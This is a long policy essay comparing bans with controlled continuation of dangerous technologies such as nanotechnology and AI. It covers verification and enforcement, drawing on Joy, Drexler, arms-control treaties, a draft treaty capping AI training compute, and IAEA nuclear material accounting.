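# Banning a dangerous technology or continuing it under control: how each could be verified and enforced between states

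## The two strategies and the terms of the comparison

States can deal with a technology they fear through relinquishment or managed continuation. Relinquishment means giving up the technology, or the research that leads to it, permanently or until certain conditions hold. Managed continuation means letting development go on within agreed limits, under licence, open to inspection or under international ownership. States have applied versions of both strategies to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since the 1980s, writers on technology have also argued over which would suit molecular manufacturing, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that argument is about whether anyone could tell that a party was cheating.

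Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do to deter, stop or punish a violation. States may detect a violation with near certainty and still do nothing about it. A technology is dual-use if it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. A fermenter, for example, can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. A secret programme is forbidden work that a state or group conceals from those who verify. The parties to an agreement have much the same tasks under either strategy. They have to draw a line between forbidden and permitted work, check declared work, look for hidden work, and respond when they find it.

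Stopping a technology and continuing it under supervision are the ends of a scale. Many arrangements lie between them, because a ban can cover a whole field or a single application, and it can be permanent or last a few years. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the policy scholar James Hughes (2007) described a call by the watchdog group ETC for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until someone had investigated the safety issues and softened the social effects. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) proposed that researchers permanently give up only the most dangerous applications while the wider field continues, which he called fine-grained relinquishment.

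Even at their extremes, the two strategies overlap. A licensing system forbids whatever is unlicensed, and a ban on a weapon nearly always leaves related science unrestricted. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for atomic energy, combined the two strategies by proposing that states hand over their dangerous nuclear work to an international agency, which would continue it.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

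In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the argument to which most later writers on relinquishment respond. Joy, who stressed that he was no Luddite, was alarmed that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a self-copying organism or machine can spread from a single release. He also thought that these technologies would need no large plants or rare materials, so knowledge alone could enable small groups or even individuals to cause mass destruction.

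Joy then ruled out the alternatives one by one. People could try to leave the Earth, but most would stay behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. Or they could build defences. Joy took the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s as a warning about grand shields. He found a more relevant example in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a population of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous self-copying ones much as an immune system hunts bacteria. Joy objected that this shield could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots were no better, because they would come too late and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds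 of knowledge".

Joy argued by elimination, so his argument holds only if he was right to rule out each alternative. He dismissed defence in a few paragraphs, mostly by analogy, whereas Drexler had spent a good part of a chapter arguing the other way. The comparison depends heavily on whether defence can keep up with attack, and neither man could settle that for technologies that did not exist.

Joy cited the United States as a precedent because it gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the Americans had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so their own work would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. This is a good example of a state giving something up out of self-interest, but a poor one of verified relinquishment, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological programme after signing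 the treaty banning such weapons.

Joy thought verification was possible but not easy. He wanted checks in cyberspace as well as at physical facilities, and new protection for intellectual property so that firms could accept the openness that verification would require. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct, modeled on the Hippocratic oath, under which they would report forbidden work even if doing so harmed them personally. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He argued that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones.

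The rule explains why Joy thought the situation of 1945 was simpler. Military and commercial uses of nuclear technology could reasonably be separated, bomb tests were hard to miss, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can't be separated in that way, and companies everywhere pursue these technologies for profit. So Joy called for a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". His optimism had little basis, because the treaty on biological weapons had no inspection system in 2000 and diplomats were still negotiating over whether to add one.

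"Directly proportional" is also a figure of speech, as nobody has units for either quantity. A more serious limit is that the rule covers only recognition, or how hard it is for an inspector to classify an activity in front of him. It does not cover activities he never sees, and a laboratory doing something unmistakably forbidden is still safe from detection if nobody knows where it is. Verification has to include both finding activities and classifying them, two problems that Drexler had separated fourteen years earlier.

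### Drexler's seven options

Drexler wrote about advanced AI and "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected an organisation controlled by one or more governments to develop these technologies first, and called it the leading force. He then considered how people might stop or steer the race.

Drexler argued that personal restraint, meaning that individual researchers decline the work, changes little because others will do it. He thought local suppression, meaning laws against certain research in one city, country or alliance, does harm if it succeeds. A popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so the most it can achieve is to hand the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler distinguished this from unilateral nuclear disarmament, for which he thought one could make a reasonable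 case. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy it or rule its people, so they leave room for resistance, while assemblers and advanced AI might leave none.

A verifiable worldwide ban seemed to him more promising, but he gave two reasons for thinking that it would fail. The first was that no clear boundary separates the dangerous technologies from ordinary research. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, so work on them is distinct from other activities and a treaty can define it. Biochemistry, however, leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Each step brings medical, military or economic gains, and there is no natural place to agree to stop. The second reason was that inspectors could not reliably detect the dangerous technologies. Reactors and weapons systems are large enough for inspection to limit the size of a secret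 force, and therefore its strength. Replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible, so inspectors could not rule out that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was close to a decisive breakthrough.

A ban imposed by force would also be hard to verify. Military pressure alone cannot enforce a ban if nobody can detect violations, so the enforcing state would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons. It would then have to suppress its own research as well and monitor the whole world indefinitely.

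The remaining options let the work proceed. An all-out unilateral advance could not stay secret, because too many people would take part for too many years, and the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could. A balance of power fails because the technology would advance too quickly. Countries had survived lagging several years behind in military technology, but Drexler thought a lag of one day could be fatal with fast replicators or advanced AI. He considered cooperative development, in which the democracies and the Soviet bloc share their tools and results, more practical than it sounds. Under arms control each side works to hinder the other, while joint projects give both something to gain, and engineers share the language of mathematics and diagrams. He mentioned the joint American-Soviet space mission of the 1970s. Yet he noted that balance does not ensure safety, since two gunmen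 with drawn weapons are also balanced and whoever fires first wins.

Drexler observed that to verify an arms control agreement on AI or nanotechnology, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and intimately, working together as closely as in the most thorough cooperation imaginable. He called this curious but did not pursue it, although it bears on his whole list.

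His own recommendation combined several of the options. He thought the democracies should keep a comfortable lead, contain assemblers in sealed laboratories, publish as little as possible about how they made the first ones, and use the time to build active shields. He also saw a role for international agreements and for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", so he accepted some kinds of relinquishment, but he opposed staking survival on a general halt.

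### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended him against people who thought them far-fetched. They disagreed, he said, about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how broad it should be. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a field such as nanotechnology was also untenable, he argued, because it results from a general trend towards miniaturisation and countless groups pursue it for different reasons, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the dangerous expertise, and deprive cancer patients of treatments.

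Part of this criticism does not apply to Joy, who spoke of technologies that are too dangerous and certain kinds of knowledge, but never specified how much of each field he meant. Kurzweil's argument about work moving underground is harder to dismiss, although he did not demonstrate it. Work that moves underground loses journals, suppliers, recruits and money, and how far it can get without them depends on the technology.

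Kurzweil's positive proposals were more concrete. Nanotechnologists would renounce any physical device that can copy itself in a natural environment, a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. They would also renounce self-copying devices that carry their own instructions. Instead, each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle designed this system and called it the "broadcast architecture". Kurzweil admitted that nothing similar is possible with living organisms. He added regulatory oversight, technical "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and acknowledged that the surveillance would strain privacy.

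He offered the computer virus as a test case because it also copies itself, and he put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of the networks that carry them. He granted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that a deadlier threat would draw a more vigorous response. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because defenders learned to handle computer viruses by suffering a great many of them, and learning that way is of limited comfort when a single failure could be a catastrophe.

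The philosopher Max More gave Joy a less conciliatory answer in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw little hope of stopping the rest. He welcomed fine-grained limits among those willing to accept them, but said less cautious developers would refuse even these. He concluded that open societies should speed up, so that they would have the best defences when an attack or accident came from outside.

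More also had an ethical objection that no inspection system could answer. He argued that relinquishment would prolong illness, ageing and death for billions, and that even if it did improve the odds of survival, that would not make it the right choice for anyone who values knowledge and progress above safety. He acknowledged that he and Joy disagreed here about what matters. His factual argument, however, is open to challenge. Nine states have nuclear weapons eighty-one years after the first explosion, and many more could have built them. That record fails the standard of total prevention, but it hardly suggests that agreements make no difference.

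The legal scholar John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, applied the military version of the argument to AI alone. He argued that AI is so central to modern military power that relinquishing or inhibiting it would empower the worst nations on earth. He judged both relinquishment and the regulation of harmful kinds of AI infeasible. He wanted governments to support "friendly" AI instead, meaning AI that will not endanger humans, partly because AI could help people analyse the risks of other fast-moving technologies. His claim about the worst nations depends on the unstated premise that they would continue while the others stopped. That is true of unilateral restraint, but under a mutual agreement it is true only if cheats escape detection or the other parties detect them and let them continue.

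Hughes differed from all three in wanting strong international controls. He accepted that the threats were real, but he thought that bans were politically impossible because the technologies bring such benefits, and that voluntary codes were inadequate. He proposed transnational agencies with powers of surveillance and verification, and triggers for enforcement ranging from economic sanctions to military force. His examples included satellites that look for the heat of rogue nanomachines. He also cited a proposal by the biologist George Church that makers of DNA synthesisers fit them with electronic locators, program them to refuse dangerous sequences and sell them only to approved laboratories.

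Hughes acknowledged weaknesses in his own scheme. The monitoring would have to be more invasive than that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, and states had resisted much less invasive monitoring. Neither the United States nor Russia, for example, had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspection of nuclear sites in their arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s. He thought that violators could deceive any monitoring system, and that laboratories had become so small that even unrestricted inspection was becoming less useful. For AI, he considered the idea of a facility irrelevant, so surveillance would have to extend through the world's information networks. His dismissal of facilities looks premature, since today's leading AI systems are trained in large data centres. He also argued that a ban would block research on defences, which is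 true of a ban on all work with dangerous pathogens but not of one that forbids only hostile purposes.

### What the verification objection counts against

A common claim in these replies is that nobody could verify a ban. If that is right, it should also be a problem for the alternatives, because every form of managed continuation forbids something.

Drexler, for example, could find no stopping point among the small steps of AI development, and a licence that allows development up to some limit has to set that limit somewhere among the same steps. Inspection may even be harder under licences than under a ban. Where states have closed a whole field, any sign of activity is suspicious, whereas under licences the inspector has to tell one experiment from another in the same building, with the same staff and equipment. By Joy's rule, then, a broader ban should be easier to check, provided that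 it extends as far as a real gap between activities. Nuclear weapons have such a gap at the rare isotopes. Where there is no gap, widening the ban only shifts the dispute to the next field and sacrifices more medicine and trade.

Secrecy also threatens both strategies, since Drexler's basement hacker can break a licence as easily as a ban. Merkle's server restrains only devices whose builders chose to depend on it, and somebody has to find the builders who did not. Kurzweil's answer was regulators and surveillance, more or less the instruments Joy asked for. Hughes relied on inspections that he said cheats could deceive. More and McGinnis were more consistent, since More doubted that fine-grained limits would bind everyone and McGinnis rejected regulation along with relinquishment. But their alternative of getting ahead does not solve the verification problem, and it depends on winning a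 race and on the winner being able to defend everyone else.

Drexler's remark about inspection and cooperation is the clearest statement of this point. If two rivals are willing to admit each other's experts to every laboratory for joint development, they have accepted the access that a verified ban on the same laboratories would need. If they are not, both the ban and joint development fail. The access may still be easier to obtain for a joint project, because both sides benefit and their scientists keep their jobs. But this advantage in winning consent does not help either side find a laboratory that the other has kept off the list.

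The two strategies differ in how much motive they leave for cheating and how easy they make it. Drexler expected that if safe, limited assemblers were widely available, few people would have a scientific or commercial reason to reinvent the dangerous kind. A total ban offers no such alternative. But a legal industry trains people and makes equipment that a secret programme could use, and its normal activity can hide that programme. It also leaves a cheat with less work left to develop the dangerous technology.

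The other large difference is what happens after an undetected violation. Under a complete ban, the violator may face opponents with nothing comparable, which is what Kurzweil meant by a monopoly and why Drexler feared a world without shields. Under managed continuation, the other parties have similar capabilities. How much these help depends on whether defence works, on which Joy and Drexler disagreed. If it does, the other parties can survive a missed violation, and imperfect verification may be enough. If Joy was right that it does not, the honest parties' capabilities can at best deter a state, and they offer little protection against a terrorist or an accident. A missed violation could then be fatal under either strategy, and managed continuation would add the dangers of the work it permits.

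### Three treaties

Most of states' experience with such agreements comes from three treaties that ban weapons but permit the related technology. The treaties differ in how much verification they provide for.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs for the time being, must not help others to acquire any, and undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy, including research and production. It requires the members without weapons, but not the five, to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, seals, cameras and inspections) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

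The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful or protective justification, as well as weapons and equipment for delivering them. It permits medical, agricultural and defensive research, often with the same organisms, so whether the work is legal depends largely on its purpose. It has no inspectorate. Members exchange information about their laboratories once a year, may consult one another about suspicions, and can take a complaint to the United Nations Security Council. Talks on an inspection protocol broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The United States remained a party to the convention, though Hughes wrote mistakenly that it left that year.

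The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Toxic chemicals remain legal for industry, farming, research, medicine, protection and law enforcement if their types and quantities fit the purpose. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whose inspectors visit them routinely and apply the strictest checks to the chemicals that pose the greatest weapons risk. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, which the suspected state has no right to refuse.

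## Drawing the line between forbidden and permitted work

All three treaties had to turn a broad aim, such as "no biological weapons", into a rule that tells an inspector in a laboratory what to look for. Such a rule works best if inspectors from two rival states would reach the same answer about the same room. Drafters can draw the line by the purpose of the work, the material it uses, its scale, or the kind of research. Bans and licensing systems use all four, usually in combination.

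### Purpose

The biological and chemical weapons conventions separate forbidden from permitted work mainly by purpose, a method that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Its great advantage is that it applies to any agent, whatever its origin. It therefore covers genetically engineered organisms that the diplomats who wrote the biological convention in the early 1970s could not have listed.

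The drawback is that inspectors cannot see a purpose and have to infer it from whether the fermenters, cold stores and production records fit together. A plant that claims to make vaccine, for example, should not be growing far more culture than the vaccine needs. The chemical convention makes inspection easier by also limiting quantities. Apart from old stocks awaiting destruction, a member that holds more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents, is in breach whatever their purpose. The biological convention has no such lists or limits, so accusations under it tend to become arguments about intentions.

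A rule that forbids or permits work according to its purpose suits states that want to give up a weapon but keep the science around it, much as Kurzweil proposed. Managed continuation applies the same rule through licences. A regulator approves a project for a stated use, and an inspector checks that the work matches the application. Under either system, a violator would have to claim the same permitted purpose for forbidden work.

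After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant for making arms. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors left much of Germany's machine-tool industry intact and had to keep returning for surprise visits, which Germany tolerated because it had lost the war.

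A ban on advanced AI faces a further difficulty because the technology to be forbidden does not exist yet. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, and any developer could deny pursuing it. The draft therefore presumes that unauthorised development above its numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors have to establish only whether the limits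 were exceeded.

### Material

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure its isotopes, so a rule about materials leaves much less to their judgement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 used such a rule to decide which atomic work states could keep. It classed as dangerous any activity that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Work with amounts too small for a bomb counted as safe. Work with "denatured" material, which contains other isotopes that make it hard to use in an explosive, also counted as safe with some supervision.

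On this basis the plan placed no restrictions on radioactive tracers for medicine and science or on small research reactors. Firms and states could also run power reactors on denatured fuel under light supervision, because a state that seized the fuel would need perhaps two or three years to make a few bombs from it. States would hand over uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production to the international agency. The agency would have to continue this work because only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe ones. The planners expected that about half of all atomic power would have to come from the agency's own reactors.

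The Acheson-Lilienthal report also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Its example was denaturing, the addition of isotopes that make fissile material unsuitable for bombs, which better techniques might undo. The warning proved right for plutonium. In 1977 the American government disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the unwanted isotopes. Denaturing has held up better for uranium, and states still treat fuel with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as unsuitable for a practical bomb.

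The nearest equivalent in AI to bomb material is the specialised chip. Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose to control hardware because software is much harder to monitor. But chips have nothing like the isotopes that distinguish bomb material, and the researchers concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They instead base their rule on the total computing capacity of a group of chips, so it is mainly a rule about scale.

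### Scale

Arms-control treaties often set numerical limits. The naval powers limited the size of their warships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in 1974, and in 1991 they limited themselves to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads each. Numerical limits help the parties avoid arguments over wording, provided that someone can measure what is limited. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The 150-kiloton limit came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

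For AI, the usual measure is compute, the computing work used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be approved in advance and monitored, and developers may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to copy. No treaty could recall the released models, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

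The draft also requires owners to place any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a registered, monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but the limit is a compromise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limit and notes that it is twice what the book considered clearly safe.

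The limit on cluster size makes it impractical for the owner of an unregistered cluster to cross the upper training threshold, though crossing the lower one would still be quite easy. The compute of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the operators achieve, and the duration. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them at half that speed would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

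Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose a cap on training compute. Because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, they set the cap below the amount used to train existing models as a precaution. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

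Their scheme bans training above the upper threshold and controls it below. It also allows exemptions, even for runs above that threshold, in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. A government that preferred to allow all training under control could keep the same thresholds and license runs above the upper one, but its inspectors would have more to do. They need a reliable count of operations to enforce the ban, but to enforce a licence they must also read the code and judge whether it contains an unapproved technique.

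### Kinds of research

A cap on compute does not stop people from finding ways to do more with the same compute, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs, and methods of spreading training across many places that would let a developer avoid monitored facilities. They also cover advances in manufacturing AI chips and in designing more powerful or efficient ones. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains permitted if it does not advance general abilities.

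Officials would then class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research would continue, with states monitoring it and opening it to international review. States would relinquish banned research entirely. They could not conduct or permit it, or fund, teach, publish or host it elsewhere. The draft leaves officials to decide which research belongs in each class, and they may move the boundary as the field changes.

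Rules about research can be fairly clear when they name specific experiments. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. An inspector with access to the laboratory could apply that rule by identifying the organism and the procedure. A rule against work that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" is much harder to apply, because the inspector has to predict what the work will lead to. Two honest experts could read the same notebook and disagree, and the researcher may not know what the method is good for until the experiment is over.

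*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses broader wording, which would leave inspectors less to interpret and states less to dispute. It restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and all research on approaches to AI other than machine learning. But the rule would also catch harmless research, such as a method that only made an existing kind of chatbot cheaper to run.

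### Whether Joy's rule holds

Joy expected verification to become harder as forbidden work became harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Vaynman and Volpe offer the most systematic evidence on this, from a study of 24 weapons technologies ranging from firearms to cyber weapons. They split some technologies into separate cases by period, for a total of 29 cases.

They rated each case on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two versions come from different development processes, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and its cost. Each rating is either high or low, and integration is rated separately for military and civilian use.

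If distinguishability is low, the parties need more information to detect cheating. If integration is high, each inspection reveals more about other weapons and industries, so states are less willing to allow it. Vaynman and Volpe expected the combination of low distinguishability and high integration to be a "dead zone" for arms control, where states need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to accept.

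Vaynman and Volpe's cases mostly fit their argument. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect military and civilian launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for both kinds of launch. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its military missiles stood in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but they argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently.

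Space weapons are hard to separate from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s, both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to attempt it would expose too much sensitive information.

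Joy thought the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology could reasonably be separated, but Vaynman and Volpe give it a low rating for distinguishability because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. They argue that states accepted inspectors anyway because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The rare isotopes that impressed Drexler distinguish nuclear work from other industry, but they don't show whether that work is peaceful or military.

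The study supports half of Joy's rule. Indistinguishable technologies need closer inspection, but whether states will permit it depends on what else the inspectors would see. The "directly proportional" part remains untested because ratings of high and low can't show a proportion. Vaynman and Volpe also studied what kind of agreement states reached, not how often inspectors caught violations. The groups are small, with only five cases in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, where a lack of interest might explain the lack of a treaty just as well. Another is modern biotechnology, where states do have a treaty, although Vaynman and Volpe regard its weak verification as support for their theory.

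They predict that controls on military AI will also end up in the dead zone. An appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same two ratings, but the main analysis leaves both out because neither is a weapon. Their prediction concerns rules that separate military AI from civilian AI, however, whereas a compute cap forbids large training runs by anyone, whether an army, a bank or a university. This removes much of the difficulty of telling uses apart, but it also forbids many harmless ones. The other difficulty remains, because an inspector in a data centre would be surrounded by commercial and military secrets.

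### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed cap in FLOP permits more capable models over time, because researchers learn to achieve more with each operation. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in four years, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that took 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed. By MIRI's count, only about 30 models had passed even 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

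The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, and the gap between those two rates widens as they compound. Research limits would presumably slow progress, but nobody has measured by how much, so the factor of 1.2 in the first row below is only an assumption.

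| Annual fall in the compute needed | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches after four years | Time until 10²² FLOP does what once took 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (assumed, under research limits) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 25 years |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | nearly 8 years |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | just over 4 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | just under 3 years |

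The last column should worry an inspector more. After about four years at the central rate, a run small enough to need no approval would achieve what the treaty originally prohibited. The list of approved techniques would slow this between the two thresholds, where inspectors read the code, but nobody checks runs below 10²² FLOP.

The parties could lower the thresholds to keep pace, but holding ability constant for four years at the central rate would mean cutting the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the largest unregistered cluster from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the treaty would by then be regulating home computers. If the treaty also limited research, and the rate were 1.2 as assumed, the cluster limit would fall only to about eight H100s. This difference is the strongest practical argument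 for restricting research alongside compute, and it also applies to managed continuation. A licensing system that leaves research free must either keep tightening its limits or let the permitted level of ability rise, in which case it needs another test of what is safe.

Assuming smooth progress also makes the rule look more durable than it is. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the central rate, and almost eleven at the assumed slow one. One comparable discovery in a laboratory that ignored the research limits could therefore weaken the rule at once by as much as the limits were meant to allow over a decade. The estimate also ends in 2023 and mainly concerns the initial training of language models, so it is of little use for judging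 the gains developers have since made through later training or by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

### Arbitrary limits

Drexler objected that AI advances in small steps, with no natural place to stop, but a limit can be enforced without a natural boundary. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP marks no sudden change, and neither does a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, which police still enforce. To do so, they need a quantity that roughly tracks danger, an instrument that measures it, and drivers who know the limit. Compute roughly tracks danger for now, and it can be measured at a monitored facility. Requiring a natural boundary would rule out most regulation, including the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

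A compute limit is like a speed limit in that both require choosing a number and measuring against it. But a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous with every improvement in method, while the force of a car's impact at a given speed stays the same. Traffic authorities can also base a limit on long records of accidents at different speeds. The parties to an AI treaty would be guessing, with no such record unless they had already come close to disaster.

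Speed limits can work even though many drivers break them, because most speeding drivers arrive safely and occasional fines keep the average speed down. If Scher and colleagues are right that one superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty against it would have to prevent every violation that could produce one. A forbidden training run can also be harder to detect than speeding, since it can take place in an undeclared building, while a car has to use a road, where a camera can record it.

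## Checking declared sites, materials and chips

Most routine verification happens at declared sites, which are facilities that their owners have reported and opened to the verifiers. The IAEA has done this work for decades, and in 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Designers of verification for AI have borrowed some of its methods. The nuclear record is also the best guide to how much inspectors can miss at sites they are allowed to enter.

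### How the IAEA checks a plant

A state without nuclear weapons begins by declaring its nuclear material, and then reports each delivery, shipment and loss. It must also describe every plant that handles the material. Under the rules in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the state must give the agency a preliminary description as soon as it decides to build a plant, and more detail before any nuclear material arrives. The description covers the layout, the flow of material and the operator's bookkeeping. Inspectors compare it with the building, because an unreported pipe could carry material around the point where they measure it. They then divide the plant into areas and choose the points where they will check what enters and leaves.

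The operator keeps an account for each area, much as a bank does. From time to time, usually once a year, he measures everything in the area and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should end the year with 400 kg, so if the operator finds only 390 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. For fuel rods and other items that inspectors can count, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. Liquids and powders stick to the equipment and are hard to measure exactly, so some MUF is normal, and it can be negative.

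Inspectors audit the books, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, cameras record activity and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA then draws a conclusion about each state. The broadest conclusion is that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only for states that have accepted additional inspection rights, and only if it has found no indication of diversion or undeclared work. Its conclusions for other states are narrower. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under safeguards, and those for the five recognised nuclear powers covered only selected facilities.

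### How much plutonium can go missing

The agency judges losses against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Some critics think these amounts are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 6 kg of plutonium or less.

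Losses are hardest to detect at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) uses the Japanese plant at Rokkasho as its main example. At full capacity the plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a thousand times the significant quantity of 8 kg. The standard measurement error for such plants is 1 per cent, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

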